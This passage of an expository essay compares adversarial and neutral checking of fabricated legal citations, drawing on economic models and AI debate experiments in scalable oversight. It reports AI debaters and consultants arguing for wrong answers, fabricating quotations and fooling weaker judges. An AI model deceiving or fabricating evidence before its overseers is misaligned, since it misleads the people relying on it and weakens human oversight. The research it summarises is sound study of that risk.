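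Unequal access to the main databases also complicates the evidence from the lawsuits, since neither Schwartz nor Feldman could easily use them. When an opponent at a better-equipped firm finds a fake case, database access may partly explain the find, rather than the opponent's motive alone. A neutral checker with the same access might have found it too.

### Automated screening by courts

Liu and colleagues propose that courts experiment with screening documents at or before filing. They point to a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that uses AI to look for defects in requests for default judgments. eCourtDate's product page for courts, *AI Detection*, already advertises a program that checks whether cited cases exist and flags doubtful ones for a person to review. But no American court appears to run every incoming filing through a citation checker.

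Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free program that checks whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the text. Its developers tried it on 26 real filings with false citations. It can process a document in about eight minutes, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to using it. The announcement gives no recall or precision, so a court could not tell how many fabrications the program would miss or how many false alarms its clerks would have to investigate.

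Courts have begun to use AI tools, mostly to help with their own writing. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that Los Angeles County's trial court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February, and that Riverside County is testing AI too. Learned Hand's tool drafts orders and research memos. Hoodline (2026) reports that it has built-in citation checks meant to reduce manual work. In KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), Klapper, speaking for the company, says that courts in ten states use the tool, which compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites.

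Such a check might have caught the errors in Neals's and Wingate's rulings. It could catch a fake case in a lawyer's brief only if the tool looked up the brief's citations in an independent database. If it treated the brief as a source, it could confirm that a draft order repeated *Twigg* accurately. Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman worries instead that an AI-drafted ruling could subtly influence the judge's thinking. A judge who relies on the tool in this way no longer checks it independently.

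New court rules mostly leave the checking to the people who file documents. The National Law Review reports that since June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a filing in a Florida court, including people without lawyers, has had to represent that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The 10th Circuit rule that Henderson described also requires human verification. Neither rule provides for a program to check the signer's assurance.

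The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes requiring lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would reject any filing that lacked one. This would make Castel's order to produce copies a routine requirement, and would stop a lawyer who had never tried to obtain the decisions. But LoDuca did file copies in Mata, and ChatGPT had invented those too. The system would have accepted *Varghese* if it checked only by matching citations to attachments, so it would also need to compare the attachments with the court's own records or an independent database.

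## Two advocates or one investigator: economic models and laboratory trials

GPT-5 looked up citations because researchers told it to. People need a reason to look, and since the 1980s economists have asked whether two parties with opposed interests have a better one than a single neutral investigator. Most of their models assume that parties can hide evidence or never search for it, but cannot make it up. The models therefore explain well why an opponent brings out a fact the other side omitted, but they need changes before they apply to an invented court decision.

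### Facts that parties can hide but not forge

The best-known result in favour of using opponents comes from Milgrom and Roberts, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985, final version 1986). Suppose a seller and a buyer disagree about the price of a house. Both hold the same genuine inspection report, which grades the roof from 1 to 10. An unsophisticated arbiter assumes the average grade, 5.5, unless someone shows the report. The seller shows it if the grade is 6 or higher, and the buyer shows it if the grade is 5 or lower. One of them always shows it, so the arbiter learns the true grade without having to suspect anyone.

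If only the seller appeared, this arbiter would overvalue every bad roof. A sophisticated arbiter could do without the buyer by inferring the grade from the seller's silence. A seller with a 6 or better would have spoken, so silence means a grade from 1 to 5, or 3 on average. Sellers with a 4 or 5 then gain by showing the report too. That leaves grades 1 to 3, which average 2, so a seller with a 3 speaks as well. In the end only a seller with a 1 stays silent, and the arbiter knows that silence means a 1. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann describe this reasoning, which economists call unravelling. An opponent is therefore most valuable to a decision-maker who takes statements at face value.

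The result assumes that both parties already hold the report, can show it without effort or expense, and can't alter it. It also assumes that their interests conflict at every grade, so one of them always wants the arbiter to see the report. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) say their own model differs mainly in that agents have to work to find information. That difference matters in Noland, where Yadegari was silent and apparently hadn't looked up the quotations.

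### Why one investigator may stop halfway

When searching for evidence takes effort, the decision-maker has to motivate someone to do it. Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that two partisans are easier to motivate than one neutral investigator. Beniers and colleagues restate the model in a form simple enough to work through.

A hypothetical council can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for widening and, separately, evidence for narrowing. If the council sees evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it leaves the road alone. Each search costs the searcher $1,000 in effort and finds evidence a quarter of the time. No court could verify the effort or the evidence, so the council can only write contracts that tie payment to its decision.

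With two advocates, the council pays one only if it widens the road and the other only if it narrows it. An advocate who searches wins when she finds evidence (25%) and her rival doesn't (75%), which happens 18.75% of the time. A reward of $5,333 therefore just covers her $1,000 of effort on average. The council pays the two advocates an average of $2,000 in total, which equals the combined cost of their searches.

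Suppose the council offers one investigator the same $5,333 for a change in either direction. If he searches only one side, he earns the reward 25% of the time, for an average of $1,333, which is $333 more than his effort costs. If he searches both, he earns it 37.5% of the time, for an average of $2,000, which only covers his effort. He therefore does better by stopping after one search. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points to his chance of payment because anything it finds may cancel what the first search found. To make the second search worthwhile, the council must raise the reward to $8,000 and pay $3,000 on average.

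| Chance that a search finds evidence | Average cost of two advocates | Average cost of one investigator who searches both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| 25% | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 40% | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | No reward is large enough |

At 50%, the second search is as likely to lose the investigator the reward as to earn it. If he sees the first result before deciding whether to continue, he has a further reason to stop once he has evidence for one side, because more searching can only lose him the money.

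In a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard*, effort on one task reduced the chance of success on another. Both tasks received effort significantly less often when one person was responsible for both than when two people had one each.

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates is much weaker for checking citations. A fake case in the plaintiff's brief does not cancel a fake case in the defendant's, so a clerk who finds both has two findings to report. The clerk's effort is also easier to verify. A court can ask for a log of what the clerk looked up, or it can plant a few false citations and see whether the clerk finds them, as Liu and colleagues did to test AI checkers. The argument is strongest where nobody can list in advance what a thorough search would cover, as with a misleading selection of true facts.

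Timing also affects how much two advocates cost. Beniers and colleagues let both search at the same time for two rounds and reveal what they find as they go. Suppose evidence for each side exists half the time, and a round of searching finds existing evidence half the time. If one advocate succeeds in the first round, the other can no longer win outright and will quit unless the council also pays her for a draw. By their formulas, the council must offer each advocate $6,000 for a draw and $12,000 for a win, which leaves each with an average profit of $4,250. If one advocate finishes both rounds before the other starts, the profit falls to about $500, because the council can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. Taking turns is slower, however. Courts also take one side's brief before the other's response, though they don't adjust the stakes in between.

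### What silence reveals

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) assumes that the neutral investigator is on average as well informed as the two parties. The adversarial procedure still performs better because the arbiter can place the burden of proof on one side and learn from that side's failure to meet it.

Suppose a supplier and a customer dispute whether a machine arrived on time, and both answers are equally likely. The supplier has an 80% chance of holding a genuine record that settles it, and the customer has a 20% chance. An arbiter who investigates alone has a 50% chance of finding such a record, the average of the two. When he finds nothing, he has to guess, so he is wrong in 25% of disputes.

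If the parties present the evidence instead, each shows a record only if it helps. Both stay silent 20% of the time when the machine was on time, because the supplier has no record, and 80% of the time when it was late, because the customer has none. When both are silent, the machine is therefore four times as likely to have been late as on time. An arbiter who knows this rules against a silent supplier and is wrong in only 10% of disputes. If both parties were equally likely to hold a record, the arbiter would learn nothing from their silence, and the two procedures would be equally accurate.

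Castel applied the same logic in Mata when he ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the decisions they had cited, because a lawyer who relies on a decision should be able to supply it.

The benefit depends on the arbiter drawing the right conclusion from silence. If he guesses at random whenever both parties are silent, his error rate rises back to 25%, and the advantage over investigating alone disappears. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested what people do when a procedure fails to bring out the decisive facts. Decision-makers in the adversarial procedure were more likely to divide the money equally, which suggests that they treated silence as a reason to compromise, whereas Shin supposed that they would treat it as evidence against one side.

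### Law students who bought facts

The claim that partisans search harder can be tested without a theory of how decision-makers reason. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) gave 104 first-year law students a criminal case. Two friends who gambled together had met at a tavern, where one knocked the other down and threw something at him. The man on the floor stabbed his attacker with a piece of glass, and the students had to investigate whether he had acted in self-defence.

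The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter with points they believed would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. Half the students were advocates for one of the men and expected more money if their side won. The other half were neutral investigators who were told to help the trial judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and whose pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student also learned whether the lawyer on the other side was an advocate or neutral. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

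| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Average bought by advocates | Average bought by neutral investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

These averages combine both kinds of opponent. Neutral investigators had no side, so the experimenters had to choose one party and label the facts according to its interests. Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Advocates with a weak case bought about 28% more facts than neutral investigators, while advocates with an even or strong case did not search more than neutral investigators. The neutral students kept buying facts even though they lost points with each purchase and gained nothing from the verdict. A sense of duty was apparently enough to keep them working for an afternoon.

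Yadegari, who already had a winning argument, fits this pattern. Avianca was more like the students in the top row, because its main defence was at risk.

Lind and colleagues also found that students acting as advocates withheld almost everything that hurt their side, while those acting as neutral investigators passed on nearly the same mixture of facts they had found. Advocates were slightly less one-sided when they faced another advocate, but probably not because they feared exposure. Advocates who passed on more damaging facts also tended to overestimate how much of the evidence favored their side, so the researchers suspected that they had misread damaging facts as helpful.

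The researchers combined the students into pairs to see what evidence would reach the court. Two neutral investigators left the balance of evidence unchanged. Two opposing advocates also preserved it when the facts were evenly divided, but when the facts ran 25–75 against one side, they presented about 36–64, because the advocate with the weaker case had searched harder. This shift helps the court if the first facts found were unrepresentative, but misleads it if they were an accurate sample. The total number of different facts presented ranged from 18 to 20 and did not differ reliably between procedures.

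When one advocate was paired with one neutral investigator, the facts they presented consistently favoured the advocate's side. Evenly divided facts became 60–40, and facts that already favoured the advocate 75–25 became 88–12. The neutral investigator passed on helpful and damaging facts alike, so nobody emphasised the other side's facts. Consultancy in AI experiments is even more one-sided, because the judge hears only from an advocate. Adding a neutral checker to a one-sided hearing may not remove the bias, because checking each statement accurately does not restore the facts that the absent party would have supplied.

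Every fact came from the experimenter, so the students could neither invent a fact nor test whether one was true. The experiment therefore measured how willing they were to search for facts and how honestly they selected them, but not how well they could detect fabrication. It also used idealized roles, as Lind and colleagues acknowledged, and did not measure whether anyone reached the right verdict.

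### When the opponent has a hint

Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only a few experiments that had compared how well the two procedures find facts. In one of these, published in 2000, Block and Parker, with Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek, examined whether a fact that one party wanted to hide would come out.

The inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often when the opponent had no idea that it existed, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a hint of it. An opponent with a hint knows what to look for and has a reason to keep looking. The incentive inequality from Mata and Flycatcher predicts the same result, since a hint raises the chance that a search will succeed.

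A failed lookup is the hint that a citation is fabricated, and anyone with access to a legal database can get it in a few minutes without inside knowledge of the dispute. Once someone has done that first lookup, an opponent may be better than a neutral checker at following up, as MacMull was when he reported one false filing after another in Flycatcher.

### When evidence can be forged

Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on the assumption that neither side can forge evidence. If the seller of the house can forge a report that gives the roof a 10, the buyer can still produce the real one, but an unsophisticated arbiter can't tell which to believe. Silence also stops being informative, because a seller with a bad roof can present a forged report instead.

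Suppose that in the dispute over the late machine, the supplier forges a delivery record whenever it lacks a genuine one that helps, while the customer never forges anything. If nobody checks the records, the arbiter sees a record showing on-time delivery in every dispute. He is wrong whenever the machine was late and the customer has no record, which happens 40% of the time. If he distrusts the supplier's records, he has only the customer's rare evidence to go on and is still wrong 40% of the time.

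Suppose someone checks each record, and the arbiter treats an exposed forgery the same as silence. A neutral checker who exposes 90% of forgeries lowers the error rate to 13%. If an opponent does the checking instead, with the 54% chance of detection from the worked example of 30 citations, the error rate is 24%.

| Procedure | Share of disputes decided wrongly |
|---|---|
| Arbiter investigates alone | 25% |
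| Parties present genuine records, arbiter learns from silence | 10% |
| Parties present genuine records, arbiter ignores silence | 25% |
| Supplier can forge, nobody checks | 40% |
| Supplier can forge, opponent exposes 54% of forgeries | 24% |
| Supplier can forge, neutral checker exposes 90% | 13% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how advocates and a neutral checker can complement each other. The advocates supply evidence that the arbiter would not have found alone, and the checker makes that evidence safe to rely on. Without a reliable check, forgery removes nearly all of the advantage the advocates had over an arbiter working alone.

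Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, take a different approach to forgery, one in which nobody checks anything. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the true damages, and the arbiter knows only the average for such disputes. Presenting evidence has a fixed cost, and distorting it costs more the larger the distortion, for instance because expert witnesses charge more to stretch the truth further. For a true value *x* and a claimed value *y*, the cost is

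*γ* + ½(*y* − *x*)²

where *γ* is the fixed cost.

In the adversarial version, each party decides whether to present evidence, and they never both do so. In an example where average damages are $10,000 and presenting evidence has a fixed cost of $2,000, neither party finds it worthwhile to present evidence if the true damages are between $8,000 and $12,000, and the arbiter awards $10,000. If the true damages are $15,000, only the plaintiff presents evidence, claiming about $15,980. The arbiter expects this exaggeration, subtracts it and awards exactly $15,000. The exaggeration wastes money but doesn't mislead the arbiter, and all the errors come from disputes in which both parties stay silent.

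In the inquisitorial version, the arbiter decides in advance whether to hear both parties, one or neither. Emons and Fluet find this better when the arbiter cares either very little or a great deal about errors. An arbiter who cares little hears nobody and saves the expense. One who cares a great deal always hears somebody and corrects for the exaggeration, whereas under the adversarial procedure neither party would present evidence in some disputes. The adversarial procedure can do better when the arbiter cares moderately about errors, particularly if evidence is expensive to present, because parties then present it only when the truth is far from what the arbiter would otherwise assume.

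This fits inflated damages better than invented cases. An arbiter can subtract a predictable exaggeration, but can't correct for a made-up case like *Varghese* by discounting part of it. A chatbot can also invent a decision that is exactly on point as easily as one that barely helps, so effort no longer limits the size of the lie. Emons and Fluet mention that if falsification costs nothing, the information becomes purely private, which leaves the arbiter with no basis for a correction. The parties in their model also know the truth, whereas Schwartz said he had believed that ChatGPT's cases were real, and an arbiter can't work out how much a lawyer is exaggerating if the lawyer doesn't know.

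In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models the cost of producing evidence as depending on how a person actually behaved. Evidence that can be faked can still be useful to a court, provided that faking it costs more than producing it honestly. For legal citations, chatbots have nearly eliminated that difference, and may even have reversed it, since finding a real case on point takes longer than inventing one. Checks and sanctions restore the difference. If a check exposes a fake half the time and exposure costs $10,000, each fake has an expected cost of $5,000 that a genuine citation does not have. This can deter a lawyer who knows the case is fake, but its only effect on one who doesn't know is to give him a reason to check before filing.

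Letting an opponent attack the evidence also has drawbacks. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model parties who gather evidence, choose what to disclose and then face questioning meant to persuade the court that they withheld something. Without safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse. An earlier version (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) also lets the questioned party respond, which gives the court more information but does not always improve its decisions. An attack meant to expose deceit can make the truth look false. This danger is small for a citation, since a lawyer wrongly accused of inventing a case can produce it. It is greater for a disputed interpretation or a witness's memory, where no document settles the matter.

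### The case for a neutral investigator

Even when both sides are honest, opponents can spend a lot of money cancelling out each other's work. Economists call this rent-seeking, and *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (Parisi, 2000) applies the idea to the two procedures. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one side spends $25,000, the other's best choice is to spend $25,000 too. Together they spend half the stake, and their chances are still even, as they would have been if each had spent $100.

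Parisi treats the choice of procedure as a matter of degree. In the same example, if half the outcome depended on the court's own investigation, each side would spend $12,500. Some of the savings would have to fund that investigation. Some of the parties' spending is also useful, because a defendant who pays to expose a fake case gives the court useful information. The waste is worst where both sides hire experts to reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

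Unequal wealth can also weaken the adversarial procedure. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that this procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they conclude that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all of its investigative spending, while a defendant in an adversarial trial can spend only what he has. The company owner in British Columbia who faced four invented cases without a lawyer had this problem on a small scale. Irving and colleagues address the same weakness by requiring AI debaters to be roughly equal in strength, but a court cannot choose its parties.

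The adversarial procedure also gives extra weight to extreme evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a decision based on each side's most favourable evidence with one based on a neutral investigator's average of all the evidence. Neither procedure is always better, because the parties are better informed but the investigator is unbiased.

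The investigator does better in this comparison when a document is forged. Suppose five genuine repair estimates run from $9,000 to $11,000 in steps of $500. The average and the midpoint between the highest and lowest are both $10,000. If a forged estimate of $20,000 is added and nobody detects it, the average rises to about $11,700 and the midpoint to $14,500. The party with the forgery will present that estimate and leave out the others, so a decision based on the extremes is far more exposed to a single fabrication than one based on the average.

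The neutral investigator in these models is idealized. Guerra and colleagues point out that scholars have seldom questioned the assumption that judges in inquisitorial systems are more professional and expert. Neals and Wingate, the two American judges, had no side to favour, but they still issued rulings with AI errors. In civil lawsuits, the two procedures also differ less than they do in the models. Emons and Fluet note that even in countries with so-called inquisitorial systems, the parties supply most of the evidence, and the court's larger role is to ask questions and control what they present.

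## AI debates about a text the judge cannot read

Forged evidence removes most of the advantage of hearing two advocates, unless somebody checks it. The experiment that made AI debate look promising included such a check. In the winter of 2023–24, Khan and colleagues had copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, argue about a story the judge could not read, while a program compared their quotations with the text. Quanta Magazine counted the result among the first to show that debate between language models can work when a less informed model is the judge. Today's leading models are several generations newer, but later tests borrowed much of the experiment's design.

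### The hidden story

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues chose science-fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to know. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had answered correctly. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had identified as most tempting.

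Both debaters read the whole story and could write up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A consultant could write up to 300 per round. For every argument, the model wrote 16 versions, and another copy of the model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one.

Debaters put their quotations between markers. A quote checker labelled each quotation "verified" if the story contained exactly the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and "unverified" if it didn't. The judge saw the labels and was instructed to trust only verified quotations. The opponent also saw the labels in the next round.

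Twenty-one people judged 47 questions and made 953 decisions in all. The table compares them with GPT-4-Turbo in the role of judge.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | at least 89% (expected) | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from earlier readers, who answered a broader set of questions. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the story, and they expected the figure to be too low for the questions they kept.

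They also calculated how much of the judge's disadvantage each procedure removed:

(accuracy with the procedure − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

Based on the figures in the table, debate removed about 63% of GPT-4-Turbo's disadvantage from not being able to read the story, and consultancy removed about 13%. For human judges, debate removed 70% of the disadvantage if people with the story would have scored 100%, or 97% if they would have scored 89%.

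The judge with the story is the closest thing in this experiment to a neutral checker with full access, and the model judged much better with the story than with debate. Khan and colleagues hid the story on purpose, to imitate a supervisor who cannot check an AI system's work directly, so their results apply to situations where direct checking is impossible. A court that doubts *Varghese* can look the case up.

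### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants did not

If developers train models to win debates, the models will become more persuasive, and this could make the judge's decisions better or worse. To find out, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying skill from four models, partly by changing how many versions of each argument the program could choose from. The debaters played a tournament, and each received an Elo rating, the measure used for chess players. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

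1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

The GPT-4-Turbo debater that argued before the human judges had a rating of 141, and an ordinary Claude 2.1 had a rating of 0. The formula therefore gives GPT-4-Turbo about a 69% chance of winning. The ratings depend only on which debater the judge believed, so a developer can calculate them without knowing the right answers.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. The judge chose the right answer more often when two copies of a stronger debater argued with each other, but stronger consultants led the judge to the wrong answer more often.

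This is partly because developers had trained the models in a way that already made them argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones. Picking the best of many attempts could therefore improve the arguments for wrong answers more. In an invented example, a judge believes a consultant 85% of the time when it argues for the right answer and 35% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. If each case makes up half of the test, the judge's accuracy is (85 + 65)/2 = 75%. If picking the best attempts raises the two figures to 90% and 60%, accuracy falls to (90 + 40)/2 = 65%.

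In a debate, better selection also helps the honest side find the passage that decides the question. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. If a dishonest debater quotes a misleading passage, a skilled opponent can answer with the line that follows it, whereas a dishonest consultant has no opponent.

Other experiments on the same collection of stories give the effect less support. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that the judge became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but only by four percentage points. It found no such link for consultants, perhaps because the judge was more skeptical. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time,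 so the researchers first trained their judge to expect a consultant to be wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues' judge had agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so some of the damage that persuasive consultants did was due to a credulous judge.

### What the quote checker contributed

Khan and colleagues ran a smaller trial to see what the quotations added. The models could give only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, but Khan and colleagues still let the models explain their quotations because explanations are more natural for human readers. In a questionnaire partway through the project, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

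*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this trial that verifying quotations did more than the argument to make the judge accurate. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because no version of the trial let debaters mix real and invented quotations without labels. The trial shows that quotations helped the judge, but not how much of that help came from checking them.

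In a second test, Khan and colleagues changed only the labels, marking some verified quotations as unverified in finished debates on 150 questions. With the original instructions, the model judging the debates was about as accurate whichever side's quotations they relabelled. It gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. When they rewrote the instructions to stress the difference, accuracy was high if the dishonest side's quotations were labelled unverified and low if the honest side's were.

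A checker is therefore useless if the judge ignores its reports, and even with better instructions the model judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations. But a judge who follows the labels needs them to be right. In the second test, the honest debaters quoted the story accurately but lost once the labels were wrong.

Some debaters fabricated quotations. Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and shared nothing with the story's text. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of these than Claude or GPT-3.5, and weaker debaters tended to produce more than stronger ones. The program labelled fake quotations whether or not the opponent had noticed them. This also discouraged fabrication, because the labels were already in place when a copy of the model chose which of the 16 arguments to use.

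An "unverified" label does not prove that a debater made up a quotation. Radhakrishnan, whose earlier experiment used almost the same labels, pointed out that they do not distinguish a harmless misquotation from a fabrication. A debater who gets one word wrong when copying a long sentence receives the same label as one who makes up the sentence. A failed search for a cited case is ambiguous in the same way.

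The checker also passes quotations that are accurate but misleading. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain was dead." A debater can quote "the captain was dead", and the checker will verify it. The opponent can then quote the full sentence, which the checker will also verify, and the judge can see that the first quotation was misleading. The opponent catches the misleading selection, and the checker prevents anyone from answering with an invented sentence that looks equally good.

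Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could "create an alternative narrative" in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the story could not detect it. An honest opponent could protest, but the judge would have only one model's word against the other's. The unsophisticated arbiter with a real and a forged report on the same roof has the same problem.

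The winning debate setup therefore combined two advocates with a neutral program that checked quotations. Consultancy had the same program, so debate's lead of 10 points with human judges and 22 with GPT-4-Turbo shows what an opponent adds once false quotations have been dealt with. It provides little evidence of how well opponents detect false quotations themselves. In Noland, a similar program with access to the cited decisions could have flagged the 21 false quotations that the opposing lawyer did not report.

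### Human debaters

Khan and colleagues took the hidden story and the comparison with consultancy from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which people did most of the arguing. The 19 participants were recruited at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, and took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the system highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

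Each judge received a score of

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. One who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.3, so bluffing is expensive.

| Setting | Number judged | Judge's accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
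| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Debate also needed fewer rounds, and the judges decided after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. With GPT-4 as the expert, there was no detectable difference between the two. In every setting except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by saying at the start that they did not know the answer.

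GPT-4 consultancy did fairly well because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues inferred that consultancy will get worse as models learn to deceive, while debate may improve. The later experiment with more persuasive consultants partly supported that prediction. The human consultants also quoted more of the story per round than the human debaters, so their judges lacked the particular passages that the consultant had left out, rather than evidence in general.

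Michael and colleagues compared their method with adversarial litigation and considered the alternative of a neutral magistrate who investigates the facts. They objected that an AI magistrate would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, and that supplying this incentive is the problem debate is supposed to solve. This is a serious objection to trusting a model that reads the story and reports what it means. But a quote checker needs no such incentive because it matches words by a fixed rule, so it can be simple enough to trust for detecting fabricated quotations.

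### How the honest side lost

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan's team and Michael and colleagues each reviewed their judges' wrong decisions and recorded the causes, often more than one per decision. Michael and colleagues' percentages are based on only about 25 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Cause of a wrong decision | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues |
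|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used poor evidence | 67% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| The honest side did not answer its opponent | 26% | 21% | – | 0% |
| The judge overlooked evidence or a clear argument | 25% | 38% | 11% | 20% |
| The judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 74% | 52% |

In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, chose its evidence badly even though it had the whole story. It often left out a passage that proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim, and sometimes it repeated a quotation from an earlier round. In 26% of the wrongly judged debates, it did not respond adequately to its opponent. In 26%, the answer was hard to show with quotations, which is a weakness of any procedure that relies on them.

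The lawyers who missed invented cases had often not looked, but these debaters had the text and were told to win, and they still did not find or use the right passage. An opponent's motive to win therefore helps only if the opponent is skilled enough to act on it. Debate still produced about half as many errors as consultancy, because an honest opponent who sometimes misses the key passage is better than a dishonest consultant who hides it.

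It is less clear that the exchange between the debaters mattered. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates the possible benefits by adding them one at a time.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
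| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from giving the judge a case for each answer to compare. Only two come from moving to debate, where the two sides can see and answer each other. One-round debates, which allow no replies, were as accurate as two-round debates. The researchers suggested that either the models refuted each other badly or the judge gained nothing from the refutations.

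The other experiments had similar results. Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments, yet the judge was right 73.1% of the time before any training, compared with 67.2% for a judge that saw no arguments. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after only one or two rounds. In all of these tests, the second debater helped mainly because it also searched the story and had a reason to look for different passages. This is closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates, each looking for evidence on one side, than to catching a liar in cross-examination.

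### Consultants that choose their own answer

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it believes. On questions about texts hidden from the judge, their model, Gemini Pro 1.5, picked the right answer 88% of the time. The judge was more accurate overall with open consultancy than with a debate in which one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it.

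But the judge believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer and somewhat worse at accepting right answers. Consultancy can produce higher accuracy than debate and still catch fewer wrong answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, and that adding an opponent lowers this to 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

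| | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 88 | 79.2 | 70.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 12 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80.4 | 76.4 |

A supervisor who wants the most correct decisions would choose the consultant, but one who wants to catch a model's mistakes, and has time to recheck some good answers, would choose the debate. The citation checkers GPT-5 and Claude Code also differed in how they traded recall against precision.

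### When the judge sees what the debaters see

Kenton and colleagues tested nine sets of questions, three about texts hidden from the judge and six in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On the hidden texts, they confirmed the earlier result that debate was better than consultancy and better than guessing without the text, for every judge except the weakest. But every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the text itself. Kenton and colleagues wrote that matching or beating direct reading would be strong evidence for debate, and they did not find that evidence.

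When no information was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but lost much of its advantage over a judge working without help. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and four models judged the debates.

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
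| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

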